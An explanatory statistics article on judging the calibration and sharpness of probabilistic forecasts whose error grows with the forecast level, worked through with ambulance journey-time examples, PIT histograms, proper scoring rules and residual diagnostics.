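# Calibration and sharpness of probabilistic forecasts when uncertainty depends on the forecast level

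## What calibration, sharpness and level-dependent uncertainty mean

A probabilistic forecast, or predictive distribution, gives a probability distribution for an outcome instead of a single number. Meteorologists issue such forecasts for wind and rain, the Bank of England for inflation, and risk managers for the value of portfolios. Calibration is statistical agreement between the stated probabilities and what happens, so about 90% of the events given a 90% chance should occur. Sharpness is how concentrated the distributions are, and it depends on the forecasts alone. Both are harder to judge when forecast errors are larger at some predicted values than at others. Errors in forecasts of river flow, sales and epidemic counts usually grow with the predicted value. If forecasters ignore this, their ranges can contain the right share of outcomes overall but be too wide for small predictions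 and too narrow for large ones.

### Forecasting a journey time

A point forecast of an ambulance's trip time might be 36 minutes. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (Abid, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) uses two years of ambulance records from the Skåne region of Sweden and turns point forecasts into prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. In the paper's illustration, a margin of 8 minutes either side of 36 gives an interval from 28 to 44. A full predictive distribution contains many such intervals. A normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on 36 minutes with a standard deviation of 5 minutes puts 90% of its probability between 27.8 and 44.2 minutes and 50% between 32.6 and 39.4. The curve's central value, 36, is the forecast level. If the trip then takes 46 minutes, the residual, meaning the observed value minus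 the forecast level, is +10 minutes.

A forecast's spread can change a decision. Abid and colleagues imagine two free ambulances, one predicted to arrive in 10 minutes, give or take 5, and the other in 11 minutes, give or take 1. If the patient needs help within 12 minutes, the second ambulance may be the safer choice, despite its later predicted arrival.

Spread also tends to vary with the length of the trip. A ten-minute delay is ordinary on a drive across a region and very unlikely on a three-minute drive. On a plot of residuals against forecast levels, the points fan out to the right. This is level-dependent uncertainty, a form of heteroscedasticity, which is unequal error variance from any cause. In the Swedish records, emergency trips averaged 29.8 minutes with a standard deviation of 13.8 minutes, urgent trips 35.2 with 15.5, and routine trips 39.5 with 18.1. The standard deviation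 was therefore about 44 to 47% of the mean in each group. These figures measure how whole trip times vary around the average of a group that mixes long and short routes, so a forecaster who knows the route would make smaller errors.

The variance function gives the error variance as a function of the forecast level, and its shape differs even between kinds of transport. On the Green line of the Montréal metro, the variance of journey times grows almost linearly with the number of stations travelled, according to *A Bayesian Framework for Post-disruption Travel Time Prediction in Metro Networks* (2026). Variance would grow this way if each stretch of track added an independent delay, because the variances of independent delays add up. The standard deviation then grows with the square root of the distance, so a journey four times as long has errors only twice as large. On roads, delays are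 not independent, because one jam slows many streets together. In simulations of three American road networks reported in National Academies Press' *Producing Travel Time Variability Using Existing Tools*, the standard deviation of travel time per mile rose roughly linearly with its mean. A square-root curve fitted slightly worse in most cases.

A constant-noise forecast, which uses the same error distribution at every level, leaves all of this out.

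### Coverage and the kinds of calibration

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside prediction intervals of a stated probability. Average calibration means that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies over all cases pooled. Conditional calibration means that they match within groups the forecaster can identify when making the forecast, such as trips with a forecast level near 10 minutes.

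Suppose that half of all trips have a forecast level of 9 minutes and errors with a standard deviation of 1.25 minutes, while the other half have a level of 36 minutes and a standard deviation of 5 minutes. A margin of 6.4 minutes around every forecast covers practically all the short trips and 80% of the long ones, or 90% overall. Checking the pooled cases against a 90% target therefore reveals no problem, because the excess coverage for short trips offsets the shortfall for long ones. Yet for a short trip the dispatcher receives a range of 2.6 to 15.4 minutes when 6.9 to 11.1 would have been enough, and for long trips the range fails twice as often as it should. If coverage is 90% in every group, however, it is also 90% in the pool.

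Auto-calibration is stricter than a check by forecast level. Collect all the cases that received exactly the same predictive distribution; the outcomes among them must follow that distribution. With F for the forecast's cumulative distribution function and Y for the outcome, the condition is

P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y) for every value y.

Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, rank this as the strongest notion of calibration that one can state in terms of forecasts and outcomes alone. It implies both calibration at each forecast level and average calibration, since the cases at one level, like the full set of cases, are a pool of groups with identical forecasts. It is also very hard to verify, and Resin and colleagues doubt that anyone can check it for continuous outcomes. When every case has its own slightly different distribution, there are no groups with identical forecasts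 to collect. Analysts therefore use weaker checks, such as coverage among cases with similar levels.

### The PIT and its histogram

The probability integral transform (PIT) checks all prediction intervals together, whereas coverage checks one at a time. The PIT is the predictive cumulative probability at the observed value, F(y). For the trip that took 46 minutes, it is 0.977, the probability of 46 minutes or less under the normal curve. If forecasts are calibrated, the outcome should fall below the predicted 10% point in 10% of cases, below the 20% point in 20%, and so on, so the PIT values should be uniform between 0 and 1 and their histogram flat. The histogram also shows coverage, because a central 90% interval contains exactly the outcomes with a PIT between 0.05 and 0.95. For counts, where the cumulative probability rises in jumps, statisticians draw a random value within the jump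 at the observed count so that calibrated forecasts still give uniform PIT values.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, explain what the departures from flatness suggest:

- A U shape, with too many values near 0 and 1, often means that the predictive distributions are too narrow. (A mixture of forecasts that are too high and forecasts that are too low can produce a U as well.)
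- A hump in the middle means that they are too wide on average.
- A slope means bias. If the forecasts are too low, the outcomes gather in the upper part of the distributions and the histogram rises to the right.

*Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) associates a U-shaped histogram with optimistic intervals, which contain the observed value too rarely, and a hump-shaped one with pessimistic intervals, which contain it too often.

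A flat PIT histogram is weaker evidence of calibration than a bent one is of miscalibration. In the earlier example of short and long trips, suppose the forecaster places the pooled distribution of all residuals around every forecast level. The PIT of a trip is then the rank of its residual among all residuals, so the histogram is flat whatever the data look like. The short trips produce a hump and the long trips a U, which add up to a flat histogram. Only separate histograms for low and high forecast levels would show the miscalibration.

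*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) gives a short proof that a flat histogram does not guarantee auto-calibration. In a simplified version, the outcome falls in a low, middle or high band of equal width and is uniformly distributed within that band, and a forecaster issues three different forecasts equally often.

| Forecast | Stated chance of low, middle, high | True chance of low, middle, high | Share of PIT values in each quarter from 0 to 1 |
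|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% | 25%, 25%, 10%, 40% |
| B | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% | 10%, 40%, 40%, 10% |
| C | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 25%, 25% |
| Average | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |

Forecast A gives the high band a 25% chance, so outcomes in that band have a PIT between 0.75 and 1, but 40% of outcomes land there. Only 10% of forecast B's PIT values fall in that quarter, and exactly 25% of forecast C's do. All three forecasts are wrong, but on average each quarter contains exactly 25% of the PIT values. Auto-calibration, which Tsyplakov introduced in 2011, is therefore a much stronger requirement than a uniform PIT, as *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) points out. The two requirements are equivalent only for yes-or-no outcomes.

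### Sharpness subject to calibration

Analysts usually measure sharpness by the width of the prediction intervals. Narrower intervals are better only among calibrated forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues therefore defined the aim of probabilistic forecasting as maximising the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration. Their practical reason was that several quite different forecasters produced practically flat PIT histograms in their simulations. Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, add that the forecaster does this "on the basis of the available information set", so how sharp a calibrated forecast can be depends on what the forecaster knows.

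Calibrated forecasts can be useless if they are not sharp. Half of the Swedish ambulance trips ended within 31 minutes and 5% took more than 70. If a forecaster issued this historical distribution for every call, the forecasts would be calibrated on average as long as the future resembled the past. They would even be auto-calibrated, as Gneiting and Resin observe of such unconditional forecasts, because every call gets the same distribution and the outcomes follow it. But the dispatcher would learn nothing from them about whether an ambulance in the next street will arrive before one in the next town. The miscalibration appears only when someone groups the trips by distance, which the forecaster did not use.

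Miscalibration is a worse fault than excessive width. If errors have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, an interval of 36 ± 1 minutes is very sharp but contains the outcome only 16% of the time. Ranking forecasts by width alone would still put this interval ahead of wider, calibrated ones.

When uncertainty depends on the forecast level, interval widths vary, and their average doesn't show by how much. An average width of 10 minutes can come from equal intervals or from a mixture of very narrow and very wide ones. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend box plots of the widths alongside the average.

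### What makes a scoring rule proper

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into one number, and so puts calibration and sharpness on a single scale. Treat the number as a penalty S(F, y). The rule is proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true distribution. If Y really has the distribution G, then

E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y) for every forecast F.

A proper scoring rule is strictly proper if no other forecast does as well in expectation as the honest one. Under a proper rule, a forecaster cannot improve the expected score by overstating or understating the uncertainty.

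Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. One such rule adds the squared error of the forecast mean to the predictive variance, which penalizes both inaccuracy and width. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that the forecaster does best under this rule by stating the mean with no uncertainty, because a larger variance always adds to the penalty and never reduces the penalty for an outcome far from the mean.

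The same work includes a test on 16,015 real forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead. Each forecast came from an ensemble of five runs of a weather model, started from different conditions. Typical errors were 1.55 times the typical spread of the runs, so the spread needed widening, and Gneiting and Raftery looked for the multiplier that gave the best average score. Under four proper scores, it lay between 1.62 and 2.41. Under an improper score, the predictive density at the outcome, the best multiplier was 0.05, which would have cut the spread to a twentieth when it was already too small.

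### Three scores by hand

The forecast for a trip's duration is a normal distribution with a mean of 36 minutes and a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The trip takes 46 minutes, two standard deviations above the forecast level.

**Log score.** With f for the predictive density,

LogS(f, y) = −ln f(y).

The density at 46 minutes is 0.0108, so the score is 4.53. It is easy to check that this rule is proper. If the true standard deviation is 5 minutes, a forecaster who states 5 minutes will average 3.03 over many trips, compared with 3.35 for one who states 10 minutes and 3.84 for one who states 2.5 minutes. For a normal forecast, the penalty grows with the square of the residual, so the average is sensitive to a few extreme cases.

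**CRPS.** The continuous ranked probability score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces to work by Matheson and Winkler in 1976, uses the cumulative distribution:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where the integral runs over all values x, and 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. At every threshold x the forecast contains a probability that the trip is over by then, and the score adds up the squared errors of these probabilities. At 41 minutes, for instance, the stated probability is 0.84 and the ambulance is still on the road, so the squared error is 0.71. The squared errors at 26, 31, 36, 41 and 46 minutes are 0.00, 0.03, 0.25, 0.71 and 0.96. Joining these points with straight lines and taking the area underneath gives about 7.3 minutes; the exact value is 7.26.

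An equivalent form needs only expected distances:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The average distance from a draw to 46 minutes is 10.08 and half the average distance between two draws is 2.82, which again leaves 7.26. This form is convenient when the forecast is a set of simulated values. The CRPS has the units of the outcome, and for a point forecast it reduces to the absolute error, so a bare prediction of 36 minutes would have scored 10.

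**Interval score.** For a central interval from l to u with stated probability 1 − α,

IS(l, u; y) = (u − l) + (2/α) max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) max(y − u, 0).

The 90% interval is 16.4 minutes wide, and the outcome lies 1.78 minutes above its upper end. With α = 0.1 the factor 2/α is 20, so the penalty for the miss is 35.5 and the total score is 52.0. This factor makes the rule proper. Moving the upper end out by a minute always adds 1 to the width, and it reduces the penalty by 20 whenever the outcome lies beyond. The move lowers the expected score as long as the chance of that exceeds 5%, so the forecaster does best to put the upper end at the true 95% point. Other proper penalties for such intervals exist, but *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) shows that this is the only one that meets certain natural conditions, for example that shifting all values by a constant leaves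 the score unchanged.

A second outcome and a wider forecast, both with the same level of 36 minutes, show how the penalties trade width against error.

| Standard deviation stated | Trip takes | Log score | CRPS (minutes) | 90% interval score (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 38 minutes | 2.61 | 1.48 | 16.4 |
| 5 minutes | 46 minutes | 4.53 | 7.26 | 52.0 |
| 10 minutes | 38 minutes | 3.24 | 2.50 | 32.9 |
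| 10 minutes | 46 minutes | 3.72 | 6.02 | 32.9 |

The narrower forecast scores better on the ordinary trip and worse on the slow one. A single case gives little evidence about which forecast is better, so analysts compare forecasts by their average scores over the same set of cases.

### Correct coverage with the narrowest intervals

Gneiting and Raftery tested whether it is safe to fix coverage at the stated value and then choose the forecast with the smallest average width. They used an artificial series with level-dependent noise. Given the previous value, the next one is normally distributed with mean m, the forecast level, and standard deviation |1 + m|. They computed 100,000 95% intervals from each of three sources: the true conditional distribution, the historical distribution of the whole series, and a formula that minimises average width while keeping coverage at 95%.

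| 95% interval | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True conditional distribution | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Historical distribution | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The width-minimising formula reduces average width by setting a margin that is a larger multiple of the error standard deviation where that standard deviation is small. When the standard deviation is 0.1, the margin is 2.9 standard deviations, which covers 99.7% of outcomes. When it is 4, the margin is only 1.1 standard deviations and covers 73%, and from 7.36 upwards the interval shrinks to a single point. Coverage and average width both look excellent, yet the intervals miss most often where the outcome is most uncertain. The interval score is worse because misses at those levels tend to be large, and the penalty grows with the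 distance.

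## A simulated example: noise proportional to the forecast

Suppose a dispatcher has equal numbers of trips with forecast levels of 10, 20 and 40 minutes. The errors are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 times the level, or 2, 4 and 8 minutes. One forecaster knows this and states the true distribution for every trip. Another assumes constant noise and pools all the residuals, which gives a variance of 28, the average of 4, 16 and 64. This forecaster puts a normal curve with a standard deviation of √28, or 5.29 minutes, around every forecast level. The figures below are expected values, which a simulation would approach as the number of trips grew.

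### Checks on all trips together

The 90% interval of the constant-noise forecast extends 8.70 minutes either side of the forecast level. That is 4.4 times the standard deviation of the errors for 10-minute trips, but only 1.1 times for 40-minute trips. The last column of the table uses standardised residuals (z-scores), which are residuals divided by the stated standard deviation.

| Forecast level | True standard deviation | Coverage of the 90% interval | Coverage of the 50% interval | Root mean squared z-score |
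|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 100.0% | 92.6% | 0.38 |
| 20 minutes | 4 minutes | 97.0% | 62.8% | 0.76 |
| 40 minutes | 8 minutes | 72.3% | 34.4% | 1.51 |
| All trips | | 89.8% | 63.3% | 1.00 |

In a sample of 300 trips, observed coverage has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 89.8% from 90%. The close match is partly luck, because the pooled errors have a sharper peak and longer tails than a normal curve with the same variance, and the two distributions happen to agree at about 90%. Intervals with stated probabilities of 50%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% cover 63%, 84%, 90%, 93% and 97% of the trips. An analyst who checked all five intervals would see that something was wrong, but could easily conclude that the errors are heavy-tailed on every trip, when they are actually normal at each forecast level.

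The PIT histogram isn't flat either. From the lowest tenth to the middle, the bars contain 8%, 6%, 9%, 12% and 15% of the trips, and the upper half mirrors the lower. The forecasts are too wide for the 10-minute trips and too narrow for the 40-minute ones, but the hump in the middle would usually be read as a sign that they are too wide for all trips.

The forecaster could replace the normal curve with the pooled residuals themselves, placed around every forecast level. This flattens the histogram, for the reason given in the previous section. The 90% margin becomes 8.79 minutes and the 50% margin 2.50 minutes, and both intervals now have exactly the right coverage overall. But from the lowest forecast level to the highest, the 90% interval still covers 100%, 97% and 73% of trips, and the 50% interval covers 79%, 47% and 24%.

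The new 50% interval is also narrower than the true one (5.0 minutes against an average of 6.3), so comparing average widths among intervals with correct overall coverage would again favour the wrong forecaster. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025) write in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* that such comparisons are common in practice, and that many conformal methods, which set margins from past errors, achieve correct overall coverage with intervals of a fixed length.

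### The mean squared z-score

If the stated standard deviations are right, the squared z-scores average 1. For the constant-noise forecast they average exactly 1, because the forecaster chose the standard deviation of 5.29 minutes to match the pooled residuals.

Jan Christian Refsgaard recommends this check for personal forecasts in a LessWrong forum post, *Use Normal Predictions*. A forecaster can state a normal distribution for Joe Biden's share of the 2020 popular vote, with a mean of 54% and a standard deviation of 3 points, instead of a 91% chance that he wins it. Biden got 52%, a z-score of −0.67. Refsgaard had also predicted 15,000 Danish COVID deaths by the start of 2022, with a standard deviation of 5,000. The actual figure was 3,200, a z-score of −2.36. The root mean square of the two z-scores is 1.73, so on this evidence Refsgaard's future intervals should be 73% wider. A yes-or-no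 forecast that came true would have given no reason for this correction.

A commenter on the post, SimonM, preferred the method of the forecasting site Metaculus, which uses the PIT of each outcome and works for any continuous distribution. SimonM also doubted that two forecasts could support a correction to three significant figures. That doubt is justified, because if the errors are normal, a 90% confidence interval for the factor runs from 1.0 to 7.7. Refsgaard agreed that the uncertainty was huge, but argued that squared z-scores need less data than a check for uniform PIT values, and that few people write down more than 20 predictions a year. Refsgaard is right about squared z-scores if the errors are normal and the forecast standard deviations are all wrong by the same factor, because the sum of squared z-scores then contains all the information about that factor. For the trips, where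 the factor varies, the mean squared z-score is exactly 1 and suggests no correction, but the PIT histogram at least shows a hump.

A single factor fails for the constant-noise forecast, even though that forecast comes from one model. The stated standard deviation needs multiplying by 0.38, 0.76 or 1.51, depending on the level. SimonM thought a single factor made more sense for one model that issues many forecasts. SimonM's more fundamental objection was that a single factor treats errors about vote shares and errors about COVID deaths as if they came from a similar process.

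Other commenters pointed out that a forecaster with the right spread but the wrong mean would also fail the check, and that normal curves understate the chance of extreme events. Refsgaard accepted both points and added that people who keep getting the mean wrong should state wider distributions. Another commenter rightly worried that a forecaster who knew nothing could still reach a value of 1 by tuning a generic mean and spread, since the check measures only calibration.

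One reader suggested the log score instead. For normal forecasts the two are closely related, as *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) shows. With angle brackets for averages over cases and σ for the stated standard deviation,

average log score = ½ (⟨z²⟩ + ⟨ln σ²⟩ + ln 2π).

The term ⟨z²⟩ measures average calibration, and ⟨ln σ²⟩ rewards small stated uncertainties. Both trip forecasters have ⟨z²⟩ = 1, so their log scores differ only because of the sharpness term, ⟨ln σ²⟩, which is 3.33 for the constant-noise forecast and 2.77 for the true one. The gap between the scores is half that difference, or 0.28.

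The mean squared z-score is much more useful when analysts compute it separately in bins, as *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) does. In three bins by forecast level, the values for the constant-noise forecast are 0.14, 0.57 and 2.29. Binning requires more data. According to that paper, 95% coverage requires 1,000 points per bin when the z-scores come from a heavy-tailed Student's distribution.

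### Diagnosis from the residuals

Plotting the absolute residuals against the forecasts folds the fan shape in half, so the growing spread appears as a rising trend. A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation s has an average absolute value of s√(2/π), or about 0.80s. The absolute residuals therefore average 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4 minutes at the three levels, which lie on a straight line through the origin. Multiplying the line by 1.25 gives the standard deviation. When the forecast levels are all different, a smooth curve fitted to the points can replace the averages.

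Analysts can compute coverage in bins of the forecast. With 100 trips at each level, the standard error of coverage is about 3 percentage points when the true value is 90%. The 72% at 40 minutes is six standard errors below the target, and the 97% at 20 minutes is a little over two above it. Narrow bins show more closely how coverage changes with the forecast, but they contain fewer cases. It is also worth checking the average residual in each bin, which should be near zero.

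To reveal the constant-noise forecaster's miscalibration, trips have to be grouped by forecast level or by something else the forecaster knew. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, criticise an earlier definition of calibration because it barely distinguishes informative uncertainty estimates from uninformative ones. They propose grouping cases with similar stated uncertainty and comparing that uncertainty with the actual errors in each group. This works well when the stated uncertainty varies, but the constant-noise forecaster states 5.29 minutes for every trip. All trips therefore fall into one group, whose actual root mean squared error is also 5.29 minutes, and the forecast passes perfectly. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) makes the general point that when the stated uncertainty is constant,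 average calibration guarantees calibration across stated uncertainties, but not across the values of the predictors. Grouping by interval length, which other researchers have proposed, fails here for the same reason.

Within each bin, analysts should compare the stated spread with the residuals, not the raw outcomes. Gneiting and Resin give an example in which a perfect forecaster always states a variance of 1, and the forecast means also have a variance of 1. The pooled outcomes therefore have a variance of 2, so comparing their spread with the stated spread would make the perfect forecaster look overconfident.

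The **Breusch-Pagan test**, which Trevor Breusch and Adrian Pagan published in 1979, gives a p-value for the trend in the residuals' variance. The analyst squares the residuals, divides them by their average and regresses the results on the forecast level. The test statistic is half the explained sum of squares from this regression. If the variance is constant, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples and exceeds 3.84 in 5% of them. For the trips, the statistic grows by about 0.42 per trip, so even 30 trips give a value of around 13.

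The original test assumes normal errors, as *Optimal heteroskedasticity testing in nonparametric regression* (2023) notes. Roger Koenker's variant drops this assumption and uses the sample size times the R² of the regression, a statistic that grows by about 0.18 per trip. Both versions test for a straight-line trend, so they can miss a variance that is high at both ends and low in the middle unless the analyst adds the squared forecast level to the regression. A small p-value does not reveal the shape of the variance function, which for the trips is a parabola that a straight line fits only roughly.

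**Estimate the power with a Park regression.** R. E. Park proposed in 1966 to regress the logarithm of the squared residuals on the logarithm of a predictor. Here the predictor is the forecast level m. For the trips, a residual e equals 0.2m times a standard normal variable z, so

ln e² = ln 0.04 + 2 ln m + ln z².

The slope is 2, so the standard deviation is proportional to the level. A slope of 1 would mean the variance is proportional to the level, and a slope of 0 would mean the noise is constant. With 300 trips, the standard error of the slope is about 0.23, small enough to rule out both alternatives. With 30 trips, it is about 0.72, so a slope of 1 remains plausible. A slope near 2 also suggests that a logarithmic transformation would make the spread roughly constant.

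The intercept is biased downward. The average of ln z² is −1.27, although the average of z² is 1, because the logarithm turns residuals near zero into large negative numbers. The regression gives an intercept of −4.49 instead of ln 0.04 = −3.22. Without a correction, a forecaster would state a standard deviation of 0.106 times the level, just over half the correct 0.2. Adding 1.27 to the intercept removes the bias if the errors are normal. For other distributions, it is safer to keep the slope and choose the multiplier that makes the mean squared z-score equal 1. The regression also fails when some residuals are exactly zero, as happens with counts, because zero has no logarithm.

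### False alarms and in-sample residuals

All of these diagnostics use squared or absolute residuals, which grow with bias as well as with noise. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 4 minutes at every forecast level, but trips forecast to take 40 minutes take 48 on average. The mean squared residual is then 16 at the two lower levels and 80 at the highest, where the squared bias of 64 adds to the variance. A Breusch-Pagan test on a reasonably large sample would reject constant variance. The average residual of +8 minutes in the top bin shows that the forecast is biased. The correct remedy is to raise that forecast by 8 minutes. Widening the interval instead would make the forecast needlessly vague and leave it too low.

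Econometricians have long known about this problem. *Optimal heteroskedasticity testing in nonparametric regression* recounts Halbert White's caution that a rejection by White's own test shows either unequal variance or a misspecified model. Most classical tests assume that the regression function is correct and may otherwise raise false alarms, according to *Calibration of inexact computer models with heteroscedastic errors* (2019). That paper names a 1992 test by Lee as an exception, but one that detects only a linear form of unequal variance. *Robust tests for ARCH in the presence of the misspecified conditional mean* (2019) cites work by Lumsdaine and Ng showing that tests for variance that changes over time also reject constant variance too often when the model of the mean is wrong. To address this, it estimates the mean with flexible nonparametric regression before testing the residuals.

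Another kind of false alarm comes from tests that check whether the whole error distribution stays the same, because they also react to changes in skewness or tail weight. *Robust Tests for Heteroskedasticity in Nonparametric Regression under Covariate-Dependent Higher-Order Moments* (2026) develops tests that respond to the variance alone. On data about men's hourly earnings, an older test rejects an unchanging error distribution, but the new tests do not reject constant variance. The older test's rejection still matters to a forecaster who issues intervals. If skewness changes with the forecast level, intervals with a constant margin can have the wrong coverage at some levels even though the variance is constant. Forecasters therefore still need to check coverage by bin when a variance test finds no problem.

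The residuals should come from cases that the forecaster did not use to fit the model. Fitting adapts the model to its data, which makes in-sample residuals too small, by an amount that varies with the forecast level. Suppose a straight line is fitted by least squares to 12 trips, four at each of the three levels, with a constant error standard deviation s. At 40 minutes, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.88s, while the errors of new forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.11s, or 27% more. At 20 minutes, close to the average of the data, the new errors have a standard deviation only 9% larger than that of the residuals. In-sample residuals can therefore hide a growing spread, because extreme points pull the line towards them. The effect shrinks as the sample grows, but it can be severe for flexible models that fit their training data almost exactly.

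### Grouping by forecast and not by outcome

Evaluating the forecasts only on trips that turned out to be long makes even the true distribution look bad. About 3.5% of the trips take more than 50 minutes, and practically all of these had a forecast of 40 minutes. Among them, the 90% intervals of the true distribution cover only 53% of the outcomes, and the forecast levels are on average 14 minutes too low. These misses don't indicate a flaw in the forecast, because selecting trips above 50 minutes selects those whose errors happened to be large and positive.

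A dishonest forecaster can exploit this by adding 10 minutes to every forecast and keeping the true standard deviations. The 90% intervals then cover 98% of the trips that take more than 50 minutes, but only 28% of all trips.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* and demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated cases. Each outcome is drawn from a normal distribution whose mean varies from case to case. A perfect forecaster knows this mean, an unconditional forecaster always issues the overall distribution, and an "extremist" shifts the perfect forecast up by 2.5, which is two and a half times the standard deviation of the outcomes. The table gives average scores over all cases and over the largest 5% of outcomes (lower is better).

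| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, largest 5% | Log score, all cases | Log score, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all cases but the best under both scores on the largest outcomes. A proper score stops being proper when the evaluator keeps only certain outcomes, because the best strategy is then to overstate the probability of those outcomes. Lerch and colleagues found that the effect disappears when the outcome is highly predictable, because large outcomes then follow large forecasts. The effect is strongest where forecasting is hard, and public attention in those fields tends to focus on disasters. The examples Lerch and colleagues give include the trial of Italian seismologists after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake.

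A weighted CRPS is a valid alternative for evaluators who care most about large outcomes. It scores every case but counts only the thresholds in the region of interest. Lerch and colleagues applied it to thresholds above 1.64, the cut-off for the largest 5% of outcomes. The perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575, which restores the correct order.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) explains the same effect with a supermarket that predicts the sales of thousands of items. Every item with no sales on a given day looks over-forecast, since predicted sales are always above zero, while the best-selling items will mostly have sold more than predicted. The average forecast for cases with a given outcome depends on how common the different forecasts are, so it need not equal the outcome. In the trip example, trips that took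 30 minutes had a forecast of 40 minutes about five times as often as a forecast of 20. The average forecast for these trips is 36.8 minutes, even though every forecast is correct.

Grouping by forecast avoids the problem, because calibration concerns the outcomes that follow a given forecast. Tichy recommends that evaluators group cases with similar predictions and compare the average outcome in each group with the prediction. When uncertainty depends on the forecast level, they also need to compare the spread of outcomes in each group with the predicted spread.

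### The expected CRPS with the wrong spread

Proper scores show what the constant noise costs. For a single outcome y, the CRPS of a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation σ has a closed form, which *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) derives from expected distances. With z = (y − m)/σ, and φ and Φ for the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function,

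CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π].

For the trip in the previous section, with σ = 5 and z = 2, this gives the familiar 7.26 minutes.

To calculate the expected score over many trips, suppose the forecast has the right mean but states a standard deviation of σ when the true standard deviation is s. In the expected-distance form of the CRPS, let X and X′ be independent draws from the forecast and let Y be the outcome.

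1. X − Y is normal with mean zero and variance σ² + s².
2. X − X′ is normal with mean zero and variance 2σ².
3. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is its standard deviation times √(2/π), an identity that *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) uses for the same purpose.

Putting these together,

E CRPS = √(2/π) √(σ² + s²) − σ/√π = [√(2(σ² + s²)) − σ] / √π.

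Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives 2σ² = σ² + s², so the expected score is lowest at σ = s, as it must be for a proper score. The minimum is s/√π, or about 0.56s.

The true forecast has an average CRPS of 4.67/√π = 2.63 minutes over the three levels. The constant-noise forecast has σ = 5.29 at every level, while s is 2, 4 and 8, and its average CRPS is 2.83 minutes. The table also shows the log score and the 90% interval score.

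| Forecast level | CRPS: constant noise, true | Log score: constant noise, true | 90% interval score: constant noise, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.53, 1.13 | 2.66, 2.11 | 17.4, 8.3 |
| 20 minutes | 2.31, 2.26 | 2.87, 2.81 | 18.2, 16.5 |
| 40 minutes | 4.67, 4.51 | 3.73, 3.50 | 39.9, 33.0 |
| All trips | 2.83, 2.63 | 3.09, 2.81 | 25.2, 19.3 |

The constant-noise forecast does worse under every score and at every level. Overall, its interval score is 31% worse, but its CRPS is only 8% worse. At 40 minutes, where its 90% intervals miss more than a quarter of the outcomes, its CRPS is just 3% worse. These differences are small because the CRPS is quite flat around the best spread. By the formula, stating half the true standard deviation raises the expected score by 8%, and stating double raises it by 16%. Leutbecher and Haiden (2020), in *Understanding the link between ensemble mean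 error variance, spread-error ratio, mean error*, also found the CRPS of weather forecasts rather insensitive to day-to-day variations in spread. A small difference in CRPS can therefore hide a large difference in coverage by level. Replacing the normal curve around every level with the pooled residuals lowers the CRPS only from 2.83 to 2.80.

Their version of the formula also allows for bias. When forecasts are biased, choosing the spread by minimising the CRPS makes it wider than the random errors alone would require. If the errors have a standard deviation of 8 minutes and the forecasts are also 8 minutes too low on average, the stated standard deviation that minimises the CRPS is 11.8 minutes. A user who later corrects the bias but keeps this spread has a forecast that is almost 50% too wide. Leutbecher and Haiden, in *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, therefore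 recommend that developers of weather models also look at the CRPS after bias correction.

### Why pooling widens the intervals on average

The constant-noise forecast has 90% intervals that are 17.4 minutes wide at every level. The true forecast has intervals that are 6.6, 13.2 and 26.3 minutes wide, depending on the level, with an average of 15.4. The constant-noise forecast is therefore miscalibrated at each level and less sharp on average.

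For normal forecasts with the right mean, this always happens. The width of a normal interval is proportional to its standard deviation, and the pooled standard deviation is the root mean square of the standard deviations at the separate levels. The mean of any set of squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance:

mean of s² = (mean of s)² + variance of s.

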